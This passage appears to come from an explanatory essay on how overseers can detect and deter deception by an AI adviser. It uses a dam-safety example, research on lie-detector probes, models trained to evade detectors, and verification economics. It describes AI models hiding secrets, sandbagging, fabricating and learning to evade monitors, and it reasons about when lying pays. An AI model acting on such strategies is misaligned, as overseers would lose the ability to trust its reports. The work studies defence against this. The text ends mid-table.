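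Some checks were far more informative than others, and the best one used conditional forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a great flood this decade, and a 50% chance that the dam fails if the flood comes, must give a 5% chance that both happen. Failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with error on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that did worse on it tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions.

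Part of the correlation reflects that better models do better on tasks in general. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error. In a more telling test, Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate. The researchers also pointed out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

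None of these models was trying to mislead anyone. Among honest forecasters, the same muddle can produce both contradictions and errors, which makes contradictions a useful warning. A strategic adviser's false claim doesn't come from a muddle. It may be more consistent than an honest but weaker adviser, and an overseer who ranked the two by consistency would pick the liar. (Checking whether a large set of probabilities fits together can also take more computing power than the overseer has.)

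### Questioning an AI model after it has deceived

The most direct follow-up is to ask the model whether it lied. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One model secretly underperformed on maths questions in English, another made up academic citations, and others held a hidden belief about whether the user was a man or a woman. All of them denied it when asked directly, because the researchers had trained them to, so the deception could not be detected from their answers alone.

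Cooney and colleagues therefore tried four detectors that use more than the final answer. The first was a separate AI model that read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The second used the probabilities the tested model gave to "yes" and "no" on unrelated follow-up questions. The other two were probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is lying. They trained one of the probes, Did-You-Lie, on conversations that included a follow-up question about lying.

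Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. When the models lied because a prompt told them to, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models with trained-in secrets, two of them fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and Did-You-Lie fell to 0.65. The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the study used only models whose written reasoning revealed the secret. It would lose that advantage with an adviser that kept its reasoning hidden.

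Indirect questions sometimes revealed more than direct ones. When asked whether the user was male or female, one of these models answered that it had no information, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Like the question about *Sex and Reason*, the translation depends on the secret without mentioning it. However, Cooney and colleagues had trained the model to act on its belief while denying it, which partly caused the leak. A model without that training could use the masculine form or offer both.

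Confessions can also mislead. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. The experiments covered 14 hidden behaviours and three ways of asking about them. How often the students confessed varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A control student, whose teacher had nothing to hide, also gave a detailed confession. It described harmful-sounding goals that nobody had trained into it, and the details depended largely on the question. An overseer who keeps pressing until the adviser admits something may therefore get a confession that only reflects the questions.

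When asked to predict their own answers, models also tend to reject deceptive ones they have actually given. In a test from *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model saw two of its own answers to the same scenario, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, and had to predict which it would give. It wasn't told that it had written either. Two ordinary models mostly rejected the flagged answer, and in one group of comparisons they picked it no more than 8% of the time. The exception was Qwen, which picked the flagged answer about half the time on a set of questions about disinformation. The models weren't necessarily lying about themselves, because special prompts had produced the deceptive answers and a model may be right that it wouldn't normally answer that way.

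Researchers now build follow-up questions in bulk to train and test probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sorts them into thirteen categories, including questions about truthfulness, confidence and sources, and questions that commit the model to the implications of what it said. In one category, up to three unrelated exchanges come before the question, to test whether signs of the lie remain after a change of subject. Another model wrote roughly half of the questions to fit the particular conversation. This approach relies less on the model's reply than on what happens inside the model as it replies, so it might work against a liar whose answers are all consistent.

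### When is a false answer a lie?

Every detection rate above depends on correctly labelling some answers as lies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They are most concerned with strategic deception, in which a model says something false because of what it expects the listener to believe as a result. A false answer can have at least three other explanations.

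A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user has a certain name may have learned only to respond to the name, without representing what the user will believe. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be fooling its owner on purpose, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is plainly sceptical.

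The model may also be playing a part rather than lying, as an actor does on stage. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and must answer the President's questions about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but also described its posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI researcher.

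Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Its false claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. By contrast, after prompts like the White House one, telling the model to stop playing a role almost always brought back its usual identity.

If a model gives the same answer however a question is phrased, that can often settle what it believes. But as Smith and colleagues point out, this may not work on a model that is keeping up a lie, because it will lie consistently. They see more promise in checking models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents, whose actions may contradict what they say.

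Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. So they trained new ones and looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. They acknowledge that this approach can only study liars that give themselves away in at least one setting, because researchers have to detect a lie somewhere to prove that a model is lying. The measured rates therefore probably overstate how often a liar that never gives itself away would be caught.

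### Training a model against a lie detector

If a lie detector works at all, developers will be tempted to use it in training so that the model learns not to lie, but the model may learn to evade the detector instead. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that either can happen and measured some of the conditions that determine which.

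Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a probe on a small share of the answers, knowing which were truthful. For the rest, they simulated a cheap reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie to the truth, and an expensive one who can recognise lies but sees only the answers the probe flags. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie the probe missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1.

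These rewards make evasion the natural worry. If the probe caught a random share c of all lies, a model that always lied would earn 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c on average. That is more than the reward for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of the lies. Yet when Cundy and Gleave used a probe that had caught 57% of the lies in the original data, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of its answers scored below the level at which the probe would have flagged them, so its lies were no longer a random selection.

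Three things pushed the result towards honesty:

- **A better detector.** With a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. When the probe caught less than about 70–75%, the figure rose sharply to over 85%.
- **Less trial and error.** Those results came from a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the reward for each one. Another method, which learns from fixed pairs of answers written in advance, kept deception under 25% with realistic detectors.
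- **A tighter leash.** Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from an honest starting model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero.

Cundy and Gleave say that the highest reward still goes to a lie that the probe misses, so honesty isn't the best strategy. The honest models were honest because they produced too few of those lies during training to learn from, and a more capable model might need fewer examples.

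Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested that worry on larger models, with encouraging results. They set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in its own data. After training, lies that the probe missed made up 34% of answers from the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and 14% from the largest, which had 405 billion. They could also drop the expensive reviewer and penalise every flagged answer with no significant rise in deception. Still, a probe's catch rate on existing lies is a poor guide to how well it will catch the lies that a model learns to tell under training, since even the largest model ended up with 14% undetected lies.

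Developers can also penalise a model directly whenever the probe fires, rather than only using the probe to choose which answers to examine more closely. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this because it can teach a model to hide its deception from the probe, but they cite Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found that a strong enough penalty for drifting prevented this.

The larger difficulty is that the lies in the main dataset were easy to label because each one contradicted a fact stated earlier in the conversation. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on one kind of material and used it on another, it raised so many false alarms that it could become impractical. The water authority could likewise train a probe on the adviser's statements about gauges and rainfall, which it can label because it knows the truth, but would need to use it on statements about the foundation.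 It doesn't know the truth about the foundation, so it would have no labelled examples for checking the probe's accuracy there.

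## When do the consequences of a lie come too late or too rarely?

Nobody at the water authority can check today whether the adviser's statements about the foundation are true, but a large enough flood would show whether they are. If the adviser expects that and has something to lose, it may tell the truth now. That depends on how likely exposure is, how soon it would come and how much the adviser would lose.

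### When a lie pays

Suppose a lie gains the adviser G straight away. With probability p, events expose the lie after T years, and the adviser then loses future influence worth V. A loss twenty years away usually worries people less than the same loss next year, so each year of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. The lie pays when

G > p × δ^T × V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from lying. Suppose the adviser's future influence is worth ten times what the lie would gain (V = 10G), and each year of delay reduces the weight of a loss by 10% (δ = 0.9). The table gives the expected loss in multiples of G, so the adviser expects to gain from lying wherever the figure is below 1.

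| Years until exposure | Cost if the chance of exposure is 50% | Cost if the chance of exposure is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

At a 50% chance of exposure, the threat deters a lie only if it would come out within a little over fifteen years. At a 5% chance, the threat does not deter even a lie that would come out in one year. With these numbers, halving the chance of exposure helps a liar about as much as delaying exposure by six and a half years.

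The lie about the dam has no fixed date of exposure. Suppose only the 1-in-100-year flood would reveal it, so the chance of exposure is 1% in each year that the dam still stands. The expected discounted loss over thirty years is then about 0.8G. The adviser gains more from lying than it expects to lose, even though it risks losing ten times what it gains.

An overseer who wanted to deter the twenty-year lie through V alone would have to put about 16G at stake if the chance of exposure were 50%, and about 164G if it were 5%. A deposit that the adviser forfeits when a lie is exposed might cover 16G. A stake of 164G is probably out of reach, so the overseer would do better to raise p, for example by verifying randomly chosen claims, or to shorten T by asking for predictions that resolve sooner. Earlier predictions help only if the true and false accounts disagree about them, and the adviser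 at the dam built its false account to agree with the true one on those predictions.

### Patience, replacement and lost leverage

A more patient adviser is easier to deter. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9 and V stays the same, the expected loss from the twenty-year lie rises from 0.6G to 4.1G. Patience should also raise V, because V is the value of a stream of future benefits. Influence worth G a year for ever is worth 10G in total at δ = 0.9 but 100G at δ = 0.99, which brings the expected loss to about 41G.

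However, even a patient adviser may lie if it expects to be replaced before the lie is exposed. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the authority replaces it for unrelated reasons. An adviser with δ = 0.99 then behaves as if δ were about 0.79, and with V back at 10G and p at 50%, it gains from lying once exposure is seven years away. Developers often replace AI models faster than that. A model that cared about its successors' influence would still have something to lose, but an overseer would need evidence that it cared.

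The calculation also assumes that the authority can still take V away once it learns the truth. Suppose the lie persuades the authority to dismiss its own engineers and let the adviser operate the floodgates. By the time the flood exposes the lie, the authority may be unable to manage without the adviser, so the adviser loses almost nothing. A patient adviser then has more reason to lie than an impatient one, because it values lasting control more.

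Even a severe punishment protects the town only if it deters the adviser from lying. If the adviser lies anyway, the same flood exposes the lie and breaks the dam, so dismissing the adviser comes too late to prevent the damage.

### The false friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an informant who may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy. Only reliable behaviour can earn trust, so even an enemy has a reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while. Each true report helps the listener, which the enemy dislikes, but it also makes his next report easier to believe. He lies when one decision matters more to him than everything he could gain later by being believed. An enemy may therefore tell the truth about many small matters and lie about a large one, or lie when the relationship is about to end anyway.

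During the Second World War, German intelligence thought Juan Pujol was running a spy network for it in Britain, but he worked for MI5, the British security service, under the codename Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories and wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each.

To keep the Germans' trust, Garbo had to send them true reports that wouldn't help them. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he reported that a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The report was accurate and postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed the letter to arrive too late. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

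Garbo tried something similar with the Normandy landings. On 5 June 1944 he told the Germans to stand by for an urgent message at three the next morning. He planned to report then that troops in Southampton had received their embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and were about to leave for France. The invasion fleet was already at sea by that hour. The German radio operator missed the appointment, so the warning arrived even later, and Garbo gained further credit for trying to send it.

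On 9 June, Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. The Germans believed that an army of 11 divisions was waiting in south-east England to make that crossing, but it didn't exist. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* recounts that on 8 June the German High Command had authorised sending the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy. Instead, the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August.

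Sobel's enemy would have lied at the same moment, since no later decision was likely to matter as much and Garbo would have little use for German trust after the war. Yet the lie didn't cost him that trust. No particular day could prove it false, because the attack on Calais could always still be to come. On 29 July, after seven weeks without one, the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

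Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely landing place, and other double agents supported Garbo's story. MI5 was also describing its own success, so the case is better evidence of how the method works than of how much of the German delay Garbo caused.

### Risks too rare to check

A lie about a probability can survive even when its consequences arrive promptly. Suppose the authority does one risky repair a month, and each time the adviser puts the risk of an accident at 1% when it knows the risk is 3%. That amounts to about one extra accident every four years. No single accident proves anything, because 1% risks do sometimes happen, so the authority has to count. The usual approximation for the number of cases it needs is

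n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

Using 1.645 limits the chance of accusing an accurate adviser to 5%, and using 0.842 sets the chance of catching the false one at 80%. The authority therefore needs about 240 resolved cases, which will take twenty years at one repair a month.

The authority would raise the alarm at the sixth accident in those 240 repairs. If the risk were really 1%, it would expect 2.4 accidents, and the chance of six or more would be about 3.5%. If the risk were 3%, it would expect 7.2, and the chance of six or more would be about 73%, a little short of 80% because the approximation is rough for such rare events. Even at 3%, there would be a 16% chance of no accidents in the first five years. Lies about rarer risks would take longer to detect. If the adviser called a 0.3% risk 0.1%, the authority would need about 2,400 repairs,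 which would take two hundred years.

Many organisations can use the same AI model as an adviser, so they can pool their records to detect its lies sooner. A hundred authorities with one repair each a month would collect 240 cases in under three months. But the adviser can respond by lying less often. If it reports a 1% risk every time and understates the risk in only one case in ten, with the other nine really at 1%, the average risk is 1.2%. Telling that apart from 1% takes about 16,000 cases, which the hundred authorities would need more than thirteen years to collect.

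### Cover from honest mistakes

Liars are harder to detect because honest advisers are sometimes wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is imperfect. They can profit by moving prices with a misleading announcement. The public can't be sure whether a wrong announcement was a lie or a mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

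An expert whose information is imperfect can hide occasional lies among honest mistakes. If the information were perfect, one wrong report would reveal a lie. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time. An honest expert always reports it, while an opportunist reverses one report in ten and so is right 74% of the time. If the listener starts out 90% sure that the expert is honest, a wrong report lowers that only to 87%, and four correct reports then raise it back above 90%. The listener would need about 290 reports to tell the two kinds of expert apart with the same error rates as before.

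Benabou and Laroque concluded that markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders when honesty is hard to verify. Such restrictions reduce G rather than increase the chance of exposure. The water authority could do the same by hiring an adviser who gains nothing from keeping the reservoir full.

In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti found a related problem with reports of confidence. In their model, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed, reports high or low confidence, and, if hired, is paid whether or not it succeeds. Some agents are honest and others want only fees. They proved that the fee-seekers won't all report honestly in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy. If the user believed every report, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so an agent could claim high confidence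 without harming its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it the true probability of success, so any exaggeration was deliberate. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When its reputation was fragile, the model exaggerated more as the immediate fee came to matter more than the future, as the theory predicts. But it made the same change when its reputation was secure. They calculated that the model's reporting would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a user who fully understood the exaggeration could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer distinguished good prospects from bad ones.

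### Do liars avoid claims that others can check?

If liars prefer claims that are never proven true or false, an overseer could look for a lack of checkable detail. Psychologists call this the verifiability approach. "I had lunch with Maria and paid by card" gives an investigator something to check, while "I had lunch and felt tired" doesn't. In *Exploiting liars' verbal strategies*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher had two coders count both kinds of detail in true and false statements. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers and about as many uncheckable ones. Counting only the checkable details classified 79% of people correctly, compared with 63% when the count included both kinds.

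Later studies found a smaller gap in checkable detail. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 26 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49 standard deviations, which gives about a 64% chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller offers more checkable detail than a randomly chosen liar. *The Verifiability Approach* (2021) pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which lowers that chance to 62%. The gap was larger for alibis but smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible, which is discouraging because a strategic adviser always has one. Both analyses called for replications.

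Warning people that their statements will be checked for verifiable details can help distinguish liars from truth-tellers. *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, describes a study in which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher gave people this warning. Truth-tellers then gave much more checkable detail than liars did. Honest people may not think to mention a receipt, for example, until they learn that such details matter.

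Simply counting checkable details would favour the adviser at the dam, which gives a prediction for every gauge every month. But Garbo's deceptive letters were also full of detail. The authority would have to count only the details that bear on the disputed claim, and it would find hardly any about the foundation. An honest adviser might not have any either. The method works best where the truth would normally leave a record, as with an alibi, and there is no record yet of the dam's state in 2056.

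### How long-range forecasts turn out

The authority might still hope that someone who forecasts well over months will forecast well over decades. Few long-range forecasts are old enough to test this. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. All of these questions had resolved by 2022.

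The table shows the average probability that forecasters gave to events within 25 years. A perfect forecaster would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the last.

| Topic | Forecasters | When the event happened | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 72% | 9% |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 52% | 13% |
| Border changes | Specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Border changes | Others | 41% | 14% |

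Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other forecasters, and better than a formula that used the actual frequency of such events, known only in hindsight. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters. Errors grew with time on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast on borders. The specialists who were ahead after 25 years were already ahead after five, which gives the authority some reason to think that skill at shorter forecasts can carry over to longer ones.

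The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters were also anonymous and gained nothing by misleading anyone. Their results show how far ahead skilled, honest forecasters can predict, but not whether an adviser with that skill will report what it foresees.

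A larger study found no such link between short-range skill and long-range views. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought the risks to humanity were by 2100. Nobody yet knows which of those long-range views is right, so short-range accuracy could still turn out to predict long-range accuracy, but for now it doesn't help an overseer choose between forecasters who disagree about 2100.

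Simple statistical models can also do well over long periods. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested such models on economic data 10 and 25 years ahead. They found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell within the forecast ranges about as often as the models implied. Where such a model exists, an overseer can use it to judge whether an adviser's long-range claim is unusual, but no such model would reveal the state of one particular foundation.

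Many long-range forecasts never resolve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if an agency stops publishing the figures it depends on or people stop trusting them. So in the deterrence condition, p tends to fall as T grows. The authority could slow this fall by writing down now exactly what would count as a failure of the foundation, who will measure it and where the records will be kept.

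### Language models over long tasks

Most tests of deception by AI models consist of a few exchanges, so a lie has no time to cause problems for the model. Longer tasks allow that time but are harder to score. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, points out that an agent can hide a failure with a later action, or correct a misleading claim before the task ends. It therefore judges each claim when the agent makes it and tracks any later correction.

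*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) had AI models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up. A second model supervised the work and kept a running score of its trust in the worker. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000, put the worker under pressure. A third model then audited the whole history and judged between 21% and 79% of interactions deceptive, depending on which of 11 models did the work. Most of the deception was fabrication. In two models examined more closely, deception became more common as pressure rose, although GPT-4o became more honest at the highest level.

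Reading the whole history uncovered 7.1% more deception than judging only the step after each event. Up to 12.6% of those extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the pressure. Xu and colleagues consider this share substantial, but clearly delayed deception seems to have been a small part of the total. The models, all released by August 2025, mostly lied immediately and where an auditor could see it. The supervisor also ended up trusting the more deceptive models less.

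Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, came closer to testing deterrence. They had a group of five AI agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent planned privately, announced what it would do and then acted. Every agent then saw what the others had done, so exposure was certain and almost immediate. In the games where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had already described the broken promise more than 90% of the time.

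In one game, diners split a restaurant bill, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word in every case in the first round, 6% of cases in the second, and 12–28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke its word in at least 90% of cases in all ten rounds. But in a game about contributing to a shared fund, both models broke nearly every promise at first and kept about 90% or more by the end. In another game, where one player had to volunteer or everyone would lose, GPT-5.2's deception rate rose over time from 10% to more than 30%.

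Quick and certain exposure was therefore not enough to keep the agents honest. The deterrence condition may explain why GPT-5.2 kept lying about its dinner order. Its agents rated their trust in one another at between 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had almost no credibility left to lose.

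## Can checking a few claims keep the rest honest?

An overseer that checks some of the adviser's claims itself has a better chance of exposing deception, and of doing so sooner. Checks cost money, so the water authority might be able to drill only one hole while the adviser makes dozens of claims. Economists have worked out how much a single check can reveal when the adviser can't predict which claim will be checked. Sometimes one check is enough to keep the adviser honest about every claim, but the claim about the dam's foundation is a much harder case.

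### One test for two skills

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, describe a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate knows his maths skill, x, and his coding skill, y, each a number between 0 and 1. He wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill, but the test measures that skill exactly.

Suppose a candidate's skill is 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding, so his true total is 0.8. If the firm decides in advance to test maths, it learns his maths skill but nothing about his coding. It does a little better by letting him choose the test. He picks maths, his stronger skill, so the firm also learns that his coding is below 0.6. If the firm started out thinking all skill levels equally likely, it now estimates his coding at 0.3 and his total at 0.9.

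The firm can learn both numbers exactly if it asks what share of his total skill is maths:

p = x ÷ (x + y)

The firm then tests maths with probability p and coding with probability 1 − p, and uses the reported share to work out the other skill. An honest candidate reports a maths share of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If the firm tests maths, it finds 0.6, which is 75% of the total, so the total must be 0.8. If it tests coding, it finds 0.2, which is 25% of the total, so the total is again 0.8.

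Now suppose he reports 0.5, claiming to code as well as he does maths. Half the time the firm tests maths, finds 0.6 and puts his total at 1.2. The other half it tests coding, finds 0.2 and puts his total at 0.4. The average is still 0.8, and the same is true of any share q that he might report between 0 and 1:

q × (x ÷ q) + (1 − q) × (y ÷ (1 − q)) = x + y

On average, he neither gains nor loses by lying. If he dislikes risk, honesty is strictly better, because it gives him 0.8 for certain. For example, if his pay is the square root of the firm's impression, honesty earns him 0.894, while the false report earns him 0.864 on average.

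A candidate who would be rejected if he were honest is better off lying. Suppose the firm hires only people whose total is at least 1, and our candidate's true total is lower. If he reports a share of 0.6, the firm infers a total of exactly 1 whenever it tests maths, so he has a 60% chance of getting the job.

### Which rewards make honesty possible

Whether one check is enough therefore depends on how the adviser's reward changes with what the overseer believes. Carroll and Egorov worked out which rewards let the overseer learn everything. In their main analysis, the overseer can treat an adviser it catches lying as having the worst possible qualities, which gives the adviser a reward of zero.

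If the rewards for separate claims add up, the overseer should check each claim with a probability equal to its share of the total. Suppose an adviser makes three claims, worth 5, 3 and 2 to it if the overseer believes them. The overseer checks them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the claim worth 3 is false, the adviser gains 3 by lying but has a 30% chance of being caught and losing all 10, an expected loss of 3. The gain and expected loss are also equal for lies about the other two claims.

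Full learning is also possible whenever the reward is submodular, which means that improving one claim adds no more to the reward when the other claims are impressive than when they are poor. Roughly, the claims are substitutes for one another. Full learning is impossible when the reward is strictly supermodular, which means that the claims are roughly complements, and improving one adds more when the others are impressive.

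In the dam example, suppose the adviser says that the floodgates open quickly and that the spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, is large. If either claim would nearly satisfy the authority, the adviser's reward might be 8 when the authority believes one claim and 10 when it believes both, which is submodular. Now suppose the adviser says that the foundation and the spillway are both sound, and the authority will keep the reservoir full only if it believes both claims. The reward is then supermodular, perhaps 1 for one belief and 10 for both.

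With two claims, Carroll and Egorov's exact condition for full learning is

reward for both ≤ reward for the first alone + reward for the second alone

The floodgate advice meets this condition, since 10 is less than 16, but the foundation advice doesn't, since 10 is more than 2. To see why the condition matters, suppose the foundation is sound but the spillway isn't. The adviser earns 1 by admitting this, but 10 if it claims both are sound and the authority checks the foundation. The authority can therefore check the foundation at most 10% of the time without making the lie worthwhile. By the same reasoning, it can check the spillway at most 10% of the time. It would then check neither at least 80% of the time, and every lie would succeed in those cases.

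Safety advice often has this supermodular form, since a structure such as a dam can fail if any one part fails. A penalty on top of the lost reward would help, as in the deterrence condition. If the authority checked each of the two claims half the time, a deposit of 8, forfeited if a lie is found, would remove the gain from lying about one of them. The firm in Carroll and Egorov's model cannot impose such a penalty, because it can only decide what to test and what to believe.

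### A claim that nobody can test

Carroll and Egorov let the firm test either skill. They don't separately discuss a firm with no coding test, but the outcome in that case follows from their model.

The firm now always tests maths. Its final opinion can depend only on the maths score and the candidate's message, so his reward depends on his maths skill, x, and his message, but not on his real coding skill, y. Two candidates with the same maths skill therefore get the same reward from any given message, even if one codes brilliantly and the other can't code at all. If some message convinced the firm that a candidate could code, both would send it, so the firm can't learn both candidates' coding skills.

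If the firm took claims about coding at face value, the candidate with skills of 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding would claim a coding skill of 1 and make an impression of 1.6. A firm that understands this ignores the claim and assumes the average coding skill of 0.5. Everyone who scores 0.6 in maths then makes an impression of 1.1. The firm overrates our candidate by 0.3 and underrates someone whose coding skill is 0.9 by 0.4.

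The two-claim condition gives the same answer. An overseer that always checks the first claim lets an adviser whose first claim is true add any second claim without risk. The adviser has no reason to lie only if

reward for both ≤ reward for the first alone

In other words, the adviser must gain nothing from the authority believing the untestable claim. At the dam, the adviser gains a great deal from the authority believing its claim about the foundation. The authority could check the gauges at random every day and still give the adviser no reason to be honest about the foundation. This derivation assumes that the adviser cares only about what the authority believes. An adviser that disliked lying or would suffer from a collapse might tell the truth anyway.

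The authority could also ignore untestable claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which proposes random spot checks on AI agents' claims, argues that even partial audits can discourage false reports if receivers systematically discount proposals they can't verify. At the dam, this would mean treating the foundation as no better than that of a typical old dam. The adviser would gain nothing by lying about it, but an honest adviser who knew the foundation was sound couldn't convince the authority of it.

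### Tying the claim to something testable

An untestable claim becomes easier to judge if the overseer knows how it relates to something observable. If the firm knew that this candidate's coding skill was a third of his maths skill, it could work out both skills from the maths test, whatever he said.

A looser relation can still help. Suppose the authority has records from similar dams in which pressure rose steadily at 90% of those with eroding foundations and at 5% of those with sound ones. The authority starts out 90% confident that its own foundation is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. A steady rise is 18 times as likely if the foundation is eroding, so it lowers those odds to 1 to 2, or 33%.

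By claiming there is a spring, the adviser disputes this relation but none of the readings. If there is a spring, pressure would rise at this dam even with a sound foundation, so the records from other dams don't apply. An authority that accepts the spring as fact considers the rise equally likely whether or not the foundation is sound, and goes back to 90%. Its estimate still depends on the adviser's word, now about the spring rather than the foundation.

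The authority would do better to ask how common such springs are. If one sound dam in ten has a spring that would produce the rise 90% of the time, the chance of a rise at a sound dam is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%. The authority's belief then falls to 57%, which isn't low enough to settle the matter but might justify paying for a hole. The authority has to get the relation and any exceptions to it from a source other than the adviser, and should preferably write them down before hearing the adviser's explanation.

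A second expert can supply such a relation if the two experts know about connected things. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) shows that comparing their advice can't detect a lie if their information is uncorrelated. A hydrologist who had studied the same hillside might contradict the story about the spring, but an expert on the floodgates couldn't. In the paper's model, experts who can decide what to learn choose perfectly correlated information, because their advice is more credible when it can be compared.

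### An adviser who always wants the same decision

The adviser wants the dam authority to leave the reservoir full, whatever the state of the foundation. In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) study advisers like this, who want a "yes" in every case. If the overseer could check nothing, every message would have to lead to a "yes" equally often, because otherwise the adviser would always send the most persuasive one. With one check, Carroll and Egorov's condition still fails, so the overseer can't learn everything.

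The adviser can still usefully suggest what to check. In Ball and Gao's model, the adviser is a seller whose product has several features, each good or bad, and a buyer can check one of them. The seller names a few of the best features without ranking them. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys only if it is good. The buyer knows the seller is steering the check towards the best features and allows for this.

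In one of their examples the product has four features. Each good feature is worth 1 to the buyer, and every number of good features from zero to four is equally likely. Working through their formulas at a price of 2 gives these results:

| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the buyer checks at random | 50% | 0.50 |
| The three best features | 60% | 0.53 |
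| The two best features | 70% | 0.50 |

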